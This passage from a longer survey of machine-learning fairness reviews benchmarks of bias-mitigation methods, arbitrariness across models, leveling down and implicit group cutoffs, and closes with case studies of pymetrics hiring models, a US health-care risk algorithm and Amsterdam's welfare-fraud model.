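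A newer system suggests that developers can control an adversary after all. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) used gradient reversal to train a model on many varied artificial tables, picking a random column in each to serve as the protected attribute. Once the user marks the real protected attribute in a new table, the model can make predictions without further training. On 120 census tasks, stronger settings gave smaller average gaps. Compared with the best ordinary model of this kind, gaps were 32% to 75% smaller and accuracy was 2% to 11% lower. But averages over so many tasks can hide erratic results on a single one, and a bank needs the model to work on its own task.

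Kenfack and colleagues also used income data from Alabama to compare their adversarial model with Agarwal and colleagues' reduction method. Their model was competitive when the protected attribute was sex, but the reduction method did better on equalized odds and equal opportunity when the attribute was age. They did not compare their model with group-specific cutoffs.

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods, including adversarial debiasing and cutoffs, on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute drawn from 44 datasets. Adversarial debiasing, a reduction and a pre-processing method tended to rank well, but the rankings varied greatly between combinations. Many corrections changed the measures by no more than 0.01. Adversarial debiasing often had a sharp trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

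These rankings don't refute Cruz and Hardt. Simson and colleagues applied the cutoffs to logistic regression, while adversarial debiasing trained its own model, and they did not compare the methods at equal gaps. Their comparison therefore still has both distortions that unprocessing was meant to remove. The study is better evidence that a ranking from two or three datasets will not hold elsewhere.

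### The same methods under different requirements

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, argue that the best method for a dataset depends on what the user needs. They tested ten methods, including LAFTR and Cruz and Hardt's cutoffs, while varying the fairness criterion, how groups were formed and the type of output.

The type of output made the largest difference. On a task that predicts public health coverage, ordinary training reached 78.8% accuracy. With cutoffs for demographic parity, accuracy stayed between 78.3% and 78.8%. The cutoffs also met the strictest limit for intersecting groups, such as older Black women, but LAFTR did not meet it at any strength tried.

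The order of the methods changed when the user needed scores, for instance to help a caseworker decide. Defrance and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each method's output ranked people. Ordinary training reached 0.81, but the cutoffs reached only about 0.69 because a yes-or-no answer cannot rank the people within each category. LAFTR reached about 0.80 at moderate limits but fell to 0.69 at the strictest limit for intersecting groups. One method that adds a penalty directly to the training loss lost almost nothing. The same problem affects Kenfack and colleagues' comparison, where the reduction had an AUROC of about 0.70, against 0.80 for the adversarial model, because the reduction is designed to produce good decisions rather than good scores.

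Gaps are larger when a benchmark defines groups by combining attributes, so a method that passes with two broad groups can fail with eight narrow ones.

In their most important experiment, Defrance and colleagues examined how accuracy itself is measured. They used records of 856 students, labelled both with people's guesses about who would succeed and with who actually did, and trained every method on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when scored against the real outcomes. The methods with the best conventional trade-off did worse on the real outcomes. One small dataset cannot show how common this is. But if the labels are biased, models that reproduce the bias look better on a Pareto frontier, however carefully it is drawn.

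### Images and language models

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked whether fairness methods improve on properly tuned ordinary training. They used seven image datasets and looked for models that improved accuracy in both groups. The table shows the number of datasets on which each method had the given effect on test images.

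| | Both groups gained | Only the worse-served group gained | Both lost | Only the better-served group gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image alterations (RandAugment) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping images by label, not by group (FSCL) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Adversary on the representation (LAFTR) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Penalty on the gap (GapReg) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Group-specific cutoffs (OxonFair, six datasets) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

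Tan and colleagues conclude that most fairness methods do not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training, and they recommend altering the training images, such as by rotating them or changing their colors. One such method, RandAugment, made the models more accurate for both groups, but the accuracy gap between the groups grew on five of the seven datasets.

The test also favors methods designed for accuracy. On celebrity photographs, the gap penalty raised the equalized-odds score, where 100 means no gap, from 82 to 94 and lowered accuracy by one point. LAFTR left the score at 81. A developer who needed equalized odds would choose the penalty, even though that result appears in the table as a loss for both groups.

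Very good fairness scores also need checking. On one set of skin images, OxonFair's cutoffs scored about 99 on both demographic parity and equalized odds. Cancer is usually more common among older patients, and when base rates differ, the theorems described earlier imply that both scores can be this high only if the decisions carry almost no information about the disease. The reported AUROC of 0.88 cannot rule this out, because it measures the model's scores before any cutoff is applied.

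Tan and colleagues also gave the tasks to models that accept both images and text. Larger versions were usually more accurate but not consistently fairer. In the LLaVA family, the average accuracy gap grew from 3.9 points in the smallest version to 7.3 in the largest. Model family made more difference than model size. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest current ones.

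Developers can also ask a language model to make predictions from tables of data and try to correct bias through the prompt and the examples in it. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) found that standard fairness methods consistently did better than this approach. There is less evidence for text. Han and colleagues tested one set of online comments, but their trade-off graph for it shows no adversarial method.

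Results from images may not carry over to tables. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods on tabular data and found that gains for one group came with losses for another, unlike in earlier work on images and text.

### What the methods cost to run

In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, reductions took 10 to 100 times as long as training the gradient boosting model alone. Cutoffs added little time, most of it spent computing the scores. Half the training runs finished within about ten minutes, but a few slow methods raised the average to almost two hours. The whole study took 20,526 processor hours.

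The difference grows when a developer wants to compare several tradeoffs between accuracy and group gaps. A reduction has to retrain the model for each limit on the gap, while adjusting cutoffs can produce the whole frontier from one model. Kenfack and colleagues' system avoids retraining for each new task but needs a long initial training.

For neural networks, much of the computing time goes to searching for good settings. Han and colleagues used 14,428 hours on graphics processors, or about 19 minutes per experiment. Tan and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours on seven datasets because they tuned every method separately. A benchmark that saves time by giving all methods the same settings can rank them by how well those settings suit them.

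### Why the Adult data are a poor guide

Many results in this field, including Zhang and colleagues' census experiment, come from the Adult dataset. Its records are from 1994, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, which is not a decision any lender or employer makes.

The $50,000 cutoff also leaves little room to tell methods apart. In the test data that Zhang and colleagues used, 3,846 of 16,281 people are high earners. A rule that labels everyone a low earner is right 76.4% of the time and satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly. The best models reach about 86%, so the accuracies of all useful methods fall within a range of less than ten points. Han and colleagues found that the accuracies reported for Adult in different papers differ by as much as 17 points, mainly because researchers prepare and split the data differently. The lowest reported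 accuracy, about 68%, is worse than labeling everyone a low earner.

The test data also includes only 590 high-earning women, so a true-positive rate of 55% for women has a margin of error of about four points. Many published differences between methods are smaller than that.

In Han and colleagues' runs with ordinary training, the selection rates of men and women differed by 16.7 percentage points on Adult but by 9.1 on the newer ACS income task. A method that looks impressive on Adult may therefore have a much smaller gap to correct on other datasets.

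COMPAS and German Credit, the other traditional datasets, are no better. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because of errors in how its data were collected, and German Credit because it has only 1,000 records from the 1970s and no reliable way to recover a person's sex. In Han and colleagues' ten runs on German Credit, the gap in selection rates between the sexes averaged 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, so a method could appear to narrow or widen the gap by chance.

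Han and colleagues advise against using several datasets on which ordinary models show no stable gap. One is the ACS employment task, where men's and women's selection rates differ by only 0.6 points. That makes the task unsuitable for studying demographic parity, but Han and colleagues also report an equalized-odds measure of 10.8 points that barely varies between runs, so the task can still be used to study error rates.

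Replacing Adult with the ACS solves the problems of the dataset's age and size, but researchers still depend on one source. Ten of Cruz and Hardt's 11 settings come from that survey, as do 120 of Kenfack and colleagues' 132 tasks. Simson and colleagues' collection is broader, yet nearly 60% of its datasets are from the United States.

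## Experiments that follow individuals

Accuracy and group gaps are averages, so they do not identify the people whose decisions a fairness method changes. Two models can match on both measures and still treat the same person differently. Suppose Adam, Ben and Clara are qualified for a job and Dana is not. The original model selects the first three, which is 100% of the men and 50% of the women. Two corrected models both close the gap:

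| | Adam | Ben | Clara | Dana | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | selected | selected | selected | rejected | 100% | 50 points |
| Model X | selected | rejected | selected | rejected | 75% | 0 |
| Model Y | selected | selected | selected | selected | 75% | 0 |

Model X rejects Ben, whom the original model selected, while model Y accepts Dana, whom the original rejected. A benchmark would rank X and Y equally, but Ben's and Dana's results depend on which one the employer uses. Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where models that perform about equally well make conflicting predictions about the same people.

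### Different methods change different people

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, looked for this effect in five data sets: Adult, COMPAS, Dutch census records, a bank's marketing records and credit-card records. They trained an ordinary neural network on each, then applied several fairness methods, tuned to reach similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. For each method, they listed the people for whom its decision differed from the original network's. On every data set, fewer than 9% of the people on at least one list were on all of them.

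This measure is demanding because the overlap is small whenever one list is much shorter than the other. On the credit-card records, one method changed 0.4% of decisions and another changed 18.4%, so the overlap could hardly exceed 2% even if the longer list contained everyone on the shorter one. On Adult, the list lengths would have allowed an overlap of about 45%, so the methods really did disagree there. The tuning was also only partly successful. On Adult, the reduction reached 77.0% accuracy under demographic parity, while adversarial debiasing reached 83.2%.

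Three other results on Adult are close enough in accuracy for a fairer comparison. They come from adversarial debiasing, a pre-processing method that re-encodes the data to hide the group, and reject-option classification, which changes decisions that the original model was least confident about.

| | Accuracy | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 84.5% | 27.9% | 8.8% |
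| Re-encoded data | 81.7% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 83.2% | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Reject-option classification | 82.3% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

All three methods nearly equalized the selection rates. But reject-option classification left women's rate unchanged and cut men's by two-thirds, as in model X, while re-encoding the data doubled women's rate. The developer's choice of method could therefore determine whether a woman near the cutoff is selected.

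On Adult, more than 37% of the reduction's changes and 15% of the re-encoding method's widened the gap in selection rates between men and women, by rejecting women whom the original network had selected or selecting men whom it had rejected. Krco and colleagues think some of these may be side effects of larger changes that keep the model accurate. Although the overall impact ratios were at least 0.90, the ratio among people under 26 stayed below 0.5 for most methods.

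### Repeating the same method

The researchers also ran each method ten times on the same data. These are the results on Adult for demographic parity:

| | Decisions changed, average run | Decisions changed in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Reduction | 18.9% | 0.06% |
| Re-encoded data | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Threshold optimization (a cutoff for each group) | 8.6% | 8.5% |
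| Reject-option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% |

The two methods are unstable for different reasons. Adversarial debiasing starts from random weights and learns from random batches, and a small difference early in the competition between its two models can lead to a different final model. The reduction produces a mixture of models and picks one at random for each decision, so its decisions can change even without retraining. If half the mixture would change a person's decision, the chance of a change in all ten runs is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The reduction was stable in one case, demographic parity on COMPAS, where it changed 31.1% of decisions in an average run and the same 29.7% in every run. A mixture in which one model has nearly all the weight would produce this pattern.

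Threshold optimization is deterministic unless it has to choose randomly between two cutoffs, which it rarely does under demographic parity but usually does under equalized odds. Under equalized odds, the method changed an average of 4.6% of decisions per run, but only 1.6% of decisions changed in every run.

The comparison favors cutoffs and reject-option classification, because both adjusted the same original network in all ten runs, while the other methods trained new models. Retraining an ordinary network would also change some decisions. Without knowing how many, we cannot tell how much of the instability comes from the fairness methods.

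### How a fairness limit can add arbitrariness

In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) compared predictions for individual students before and after applying a fairness method. They trained ten random forests (collections of decision trees) to predict student performance, changing only the random seed, which determines the computer's random choices. Before the adjustment, the forests mostly gave each student the same prediction. Afterward, about half the students still received consistent predictions, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip.

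On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, fairness methods cut the average of the two equalized-odds gaps from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, however, the scores of the less consistent half of students varied much more than before. A stricter fairness limit did not noticeably increase this variation. Another method, Leveraging, gave 90% of students the same result every time.

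The comparison may exaggerate the increase, because it measures how much scores vary and some of the methods output only 0 or 1. If a student's original score moves between 0.49 and 0.51, it appears almost perfectly consistent. If a method turns those same scores into decisions, the output jumps between 0 and 1, even though the student's position was just as uncertain before.

A fairness limit can increase disagreement between models even though it rules some of them out. Long and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single cutoff. Without a limit, the cutoff that makes the fewest errors is 0, but it leaves an average equalized-odds gap of 0.15. To meet a limit of 0.10, the developer has to move the cutoff. Moving it left or right gives two models with the same accuracy and the same gap, so two models now tie for best where there was previously one. One of them selects everyone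 between the two cutoffs, and the other rejects them.

They also prove how large the disagreement can get. Suppose ten models each misclassify 10% of every group, so each model's accuracy is equal across groups. If each model makes its mistakes about different people, every person gets a wrong decision from exactly one model. Because the construction allows any kind of model, it shows that models with the same accuracy and fairness figures can disagree this much, but not that they usually do.

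Their remedy is to average the scores of many models trained with different seeds. For any one person, the chance that two such averages of m models differ by at least ν is no more than

4 × exp(−ν²m/2).

To guarantee a difference below 0.1 with 95% probability, this formula requires about 880 models. In practice, far fewer were enough. Averages of 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on a US survey of high-school students varied no more than the original forests. The averages also kept the small group gaps, although there is no proof that they must. Training dozens of models is reasonable for forests but takes a lot of computation for large networks.

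Later work is more moderate. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review, concludes that fairness constraints can increase multiplicity but need not, and that averaging often reduces it. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the number of equally good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, so arbitrariness may be much less severe than the worst case. An agency could also have a person review the cases where the models disagree.

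It isn't clear that this would remove the arbitrariness, or how much of it reaches the final decision when people already use a model only as advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that earlier research had largely not tested this. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work by Ganesh and colleagues in which the gaps between groups also varied substantially between training runs, so an audit of one run may not describe the next.

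### Leveling down

Model X closed its gap by rejecting Ben, which helped neither woman. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this leveling down is a natural result of how the field defines success. Demographic parity requires groups to be selected at the same rate but doesn't specify that rate, so developers choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing decisions on the least certain cases in both groups reduces accuracy least.

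The earlier example with 2,000 applicants shows what the alternatives cost:

| | A selected | B selected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 60% | 40% | 25% |
| Equal rates, fewest errors | 50% | 50% | 26% |
| Equal rates, nobody in A loses | 60% | 60% | 28.5% |
| At least 50% in each group | 60% | 50% | 25.5% |

Raising B's selection rate to 60% requires selecting 100 people who score only 0.20, which adds 60 errors on average. Rejecting 100 members of A who score 0.55 adds only 10, so searching for the most accurate option leads to these rejections instead.

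Whether the loss to group A is avoidable depends on whether the number of places is fixed. If there are exactly 1,000 jobs, selecting 100 more people from B means selecting 100 fewer from A. If the decision is whether to offer a medical test and there is capacity for more, rejecting more people from A helps nobody. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses caused by limited resources from losses caused by the fairness method. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a cancer-screening model that finds fewer cases among Black patients. Missing more cancers among white patients would close the gap without finding any more among Black patients.

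Leveling down can have a purpose. When a lawsuit challenged the extension of marriage to same-sex couples in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing all marriage licenses until the courts decided whether state law was valid. That put pressure on the state to treat couples equally. A developer could similarly refuse to provide a good model for one group until it worked for everyone. But this justification requires a deliberate plan, which is missing when a training procedure lowers one group's results to satisfy a formula.

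The evidence on how often leveling down occurs is incomplete. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran a slightly modified version of Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult dataset with three fairness criteria, and each time the better-treated group lost while the other gained. An example from AI Fairness 360 showed the same pattern. They admit that the frequency is hard to determine because results are usually reported only as the gap between groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* provides better numbers. Depending on the method, the privileged group's selection rate fell significantly and by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, and its true-positive rate did so in 25.0% to 62.5%. These figures do not show how many of the losses were avoidable, though.

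The problem can be worse in image classification. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found that many fairness methods narrowed gaps by lowering accuracy for every group, including the one with the worst results. A large network can learn to label every training image correctly, which leaves no error gap on those images for a constraint to correct. The gap on new images depends on how well the network generalizes. Making the network less accurate narrows that gap if the best-served group loses the most accuracy. The gap penalty in Tan and colleagues' later benchmark usually had the same effect.

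### Minimum rates instead of equal ones

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing limits on the gaps between groups with a minimum rate for every group, such as a selection rate of at least 50% or a cancer-detection rate of at least 90%. Lowering one group's rate never helps meet such a minimum. In the table above, the 50% minimum gives group B the same selection rate as the most accurate form of parity. It produces fewer errors and doesn't lower group A's rate, but it leaves a 10-point gap between the groups.

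They tested this on Adult by adjusting each group's cutoff. As they raised the minimum selection rate, women's rate rose until it reached men's, and then both rose together. Reaching full parity this way reduced accuracy more than ordinary parity did. Raising women's rate only to its level under ordinary parity reduced accuracy less, because men's decisions stayed the same. The results were measured on the same data used to choose the cutoffs, so they illustrate the mechanism better than they predict performance on new people. OxonFair, the toolkit described by Delaney and colleagues, lets developers set such minimums.

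A minimum selection rate or detection rate needs a safeguard against selecting too many people, since a model can meet it by selecting everyone. In medicine, that would mean unnecessary tests and perhaps delays for people who need testing. Minimax fairness, a related approach, avoids this by minimizing the error rate of the group with the highest error rate. But it treats inaccuracy as the harm, whereas a minimum rate can target a particular harm, such as missed cancers. Both approaches still require a decision about how much harm is acceptable.

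### Cutoffs hidden inside a model

A model that never receives the protected attribute can still treat the groups differently by inferring it. Lipton and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 applicants to a US master's program. Men and women had nearly equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabeling 25% of the admitted women as "rejected". They then trained a model without gender as an input, using Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit.

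The limit raised the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.78, but it changed 43 students' results from admission to rejection. Five of them were women, the group the method was meant to help, who were rejected because their other characteristics were more typical of male applicants. The limit could not raise the ratio above 0.78, while separate cutoffs for men and women raised it to about 1.0 and lost less than one additional point of accuracy.

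Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, looked for the same behavior in neural networks trained on celebrity photographs. They paired nine attributes, such as smiling, young and male, in all 72 combinations of one target and one protected attribute. For each pair, they trained networks with 12 strengths of a penalty on the selection gap and used a probe to predict the protected attribute from the last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe tended to be more accurate when the penalty was stronger. When the task was to predict whether annotators had labeled a face "attractive", the probe's accuracy for gender reached 98%.

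To see how the networks used this information, the researchers trained an ordinary network with two outputs, a score f(x) for the task and an estimate g(x) of the group, and combined them as

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂.

The combined model selects a person if F(x) is above zero. If a₁ is 1 and a₂ is −0.5, someone with g(x) = 0 needs a score above 0.5, but someone with g(x) = 1 needs only a score above −0.5, so the model applies a different cutoff to each group. With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, the combined model matched the penalized network's decisions about as well as a retrained copy of that network did.

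Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's g(x) with the typical value for the other group. For the strongest penalties, this changed up to 30% of decisions, while retraining the network with a new seed changed about 7%. This is strong evidence of group-dependent treatment overall. It does not prove that any particular person got a worse decision because of their gender, since the test changes the formula and not the network. On a task where the penalty had only reduced the gap from 0.15 to 0.10, few decisions changed.

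A pre-processing method that relabels training examples near the cutoff behaved the same way. The researchers did not test adversarial methods that work on the representation. They do not expect the same result from them, because these methods are designed to remove group information from the last layer. However, the probe experiments showed that some of this information often remains.

Those who favor using the attribute openly argue that if a model is going to apply different cutoffs anyway, it should do so accurately and visibly. Lipton and colleagues proved that explicit cutoffs are at least as accurate at the same selection rates. Explicit cutoffs also keep the ranking within each group, so a woman never loses her place to a lower-scoring woman, and a developer can require that every woman selected by the original model stay selected. On the photographs, explicit cutoffs reduced the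 gap by 80% on all eight tasks that Lohaus and colleagues compared, while the penalty did so on only one.

Whether or not they are lawful, explicit cutoffs are much easier to inspect, because two published cutoffs show exactly how much the treatment differs. The two outputs in the formula can be merged into one, which leaves a network with the same structure as an ordinary one and no input for gender. An inspector who checked only the inputs would find nothing wrong.

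## Deployed systems: hiring, health care and welfare

Benchmarks and laboratory experiments test a model on existing records. Once an organization uses the model, new people apply and staff choose the cutoffs, so the results may differ from those in testing. The fullest record of results in use comes from pymetrics, the hiring vendor described earlier. Before deploying its models, the company limited the gaps between groups in their results. Outside researchers audited that process, and a second team later studied the outcomes for millions of real applicants.

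### How pymetrics tested its models

pymetrics (2023) states that it debiases every algorithm to comply with EEOC rules. The most detailed public account of how it did so comes from Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, published in 2021. For each job, the vendor assembled three sets of people who had played its games:

- The "in group" was usually 50 to 100 current employees whom the client considered high performers.
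- The "out group" was a sample from the vendor's database, chosen to resemble likely applicants.
- The "bias group" was typically more than 10,000 past players who had reported their gender and race, with each group equally represented.

The model learned to separate the in group from the out group, using 64 measurements from the games and no demographic data. The vendor searched for the combination of measurements that predicted best with the least bias, then ran the finished model on the bias group. To pass, the model had to satisfy the four-fifths rule at two cutoffs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. If no model passed, the vendor could abandon the job or ask the client to choose its model employees differently.

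pymetrics trained its models in the ordinary way and rejected those that failed this limit, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, covered earlier, changes the weight of each training example until the model meets the limit. The client never has to disclose the race or sex of its own employees, but the limit applies only to the bias group, whose members may never have applied for the job in question.

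### What the 2021 audit covered

Wilson and colleagues did their audit in the summer of 2020. pymetrics funded it through a grant to Northeastern University, paid before the researchers delivered their findings so that the payment could not depend on the results. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics but, according to the paper, those four did not alter the audit's methods or results.

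The researchers inspected the code for seven completed models. pymetrics chose five at random from recent projects and a sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests. The researchers gave most of their attention to the seventh, which came with its data.

The code calculated the impact ratio correctly, and no model used demographic data as an input. The researchers also tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the in-group's data, but the tests always caught the bias or the search corrected it. The software did not stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model. To prevent that, the vendor relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

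Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but they had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They also did not examine the yearly tests that pymetrics said it ran on real applicants, or whether the games predict job performance.

The last omission matters most. The researchers could not establish whether the bias group resembled the applicants for any particular job, but they considered the yearly tests a reasonable safeguard against a mismatch. Their audit is good evidence that the vendor ran the test it described, but it provides little evidence about what happened to applicants afterward.

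### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the vendor's records for December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information but could not veto the study.

The table compares the pooled results with those for individual positions. A position shows adverse impact if a group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant.

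| | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

In the pooled data, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which comfortably passes. The vendor's published analysis had pooled the data in the same way and found no problem. But when the researchers tested positions separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants. They tested 772 of the 1,746 positions, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

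The last column corrects for the number of tests. Even if no real gaps existed, a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would give about 39 in 772 tests. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the tests by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The limit for the kth smallest p-value is 0.05 × k/772, which is about 0.00006 for the smallest and 0.0065 for the 100th smallest. The procedure finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit and accepts that result and every one ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

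Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected result may matter just as much to a regulator investigating a single employer. The vendor's hundreds of other clients do not make that employer's gap any smaller.

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.9% of all applications that Black people submitted. Of the Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of these positions. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, mistakenly gives 26% as the share of applicants rather than applications.) If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, the number is 29,320.

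A tenth of the positions accounted for a quarter of the applications because they were large. They averaged about 490 Black applications each, against at most 170 for the other positions tested. This tenth consists of large positions partly because a gap of a given size is easier to detect with more applicants. Some of the smaller positions may have equally large gaps that the test could not distinguish from chance.

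### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI illustrates the difference between pooled and per-job ratios with a vendor that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each kind of job. The vendor's model recommends 70% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for finance jobs. Across both kinds of job, it recommends 50% of each group, so the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 1. For finance jobs alone, the ratio is 0.6.

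The strong form of this cancellation is rare in the pymetrics data, where only four of 877 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Dilution is a more likely explanation, since a few hundred rejected applicants at one employer hardly change an average over millions. Applicants' choices may also have contributed. The position-level ratios for Black applicants average about 0.84, lower than the pooled 0.90, as one would expect if Black applicants more often applied to positions where the models recommended most applicants.

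Even moderate pooling hid adverse impact in individual positions. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation, computer and mathematical jobs passed with an impact ratio of 0.81 for Black applicants, yet eight of the 48 positions in that group showed adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering failed as a group, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

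Measuring each position separately is better because an applicant competes for one job at one employer. If a biased model rejects someone for a finance job, that person gains nothing when another model favors warehouse applicants.

### Why the limit did not carry over

The records do not show why models that had to pass a bias test produced these gaps. One possibility is that the applicants differed from the bias group. Suppose a model recommends 70% of people who play the games quickly and 30% of those who play slowly:

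| | White, fast players | Black, fast players | White, recommended | Black, recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias group | 60% | 50% | 54% | 50% | 0.93 |
| Applicants for one job | 80% | 40% | 62% | 46% | 0.74 |

The model treats fast and slow players the same way in both rows, but it passes the vendor's test and fails in actual use. The yearly tests should have caught this mismatch. Neither study reports what those tests found, or whether pymetrics withdrew any of the 82 models. The audit also did not cover models the vendor had customized for a client.

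In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, co-author Sarah Bana guesses that behavior in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people inflate balloons that may pop, and someone in poverty may see risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana adds that the employees used for training may not have been very diverse. Both ideas are plausible, but Bana says the study contains no causal evidence.

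Missing data make the size of the problem uncertain. Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race, partly because some employers did not let pymetrics ask. The researchers did not infer the race of the rest. They expect their counts to be too low because many positions had too few reports to test and many affected applicants are missing. That is reasonable for the counts, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race differ from those who didn't.

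Many of the positions may also fall outside US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half named no country, and the most common city was London. For positions outside US law, the four-fifths rule is a benchmark with no legal force.

Even in the United States, adverse impact alone does not make a practice illegal, and the study could not test whether the models were valid for the jobs. It had no data on which applicants would have performed well, so it could not calculate true-positive rates, false-positive rates or predictive parity. It also did not follow applicants to the final hiring decision.

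The vendor has not publicly answered these findings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. The pymetrics document *Understanding Your Assessment* says that an outside firm audits the assessment every year under New York City's audit law. It predates the study, so it doesn't address the gaps in individual positions.

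### A health algorithm with the wrong target

In health care, researchers did have a measure of what the model was supposed to find. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as more help from nurses. The algorithm, mentioned in the section on detection tools, predicted spending as a stand-in for need.

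Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the program enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers compared the healthiest white patient above the cutoff with the sickest Black patient below it. They swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until no such swap remained. Black patients' share of places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

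The second figure measures the harm, not what a better model would achieve, because the swaps used information about patients' actual health. The researchers also trained new models on the same records. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the prediction target nearly doubled their share without any adversary or fairness constraint.

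Debiasing the original model could easily have left the fault uncorrected. Equalized odds with cost as the label would have equalized errors in predicting which patients would have high costs. Demographic parity would have made the result worse. Selecting both groups at the same rate would have cut Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to about 12%, their share of the patients in the study.

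### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures from the start. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications that might contain serious errors. Investigators could then demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project, and the city gave them the model and results for each group. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

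The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The journalists' figures for the original model show how much the choice of criterion mattered:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
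| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because the groups' base rates differ. These figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones.

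The city chose the criterion in the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false-positive share, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This criterion is also practical, because the city can calculate it by checking only the applications that the model flags. The false-positive rate in the third row also requires knowing which of the other applications were in order.

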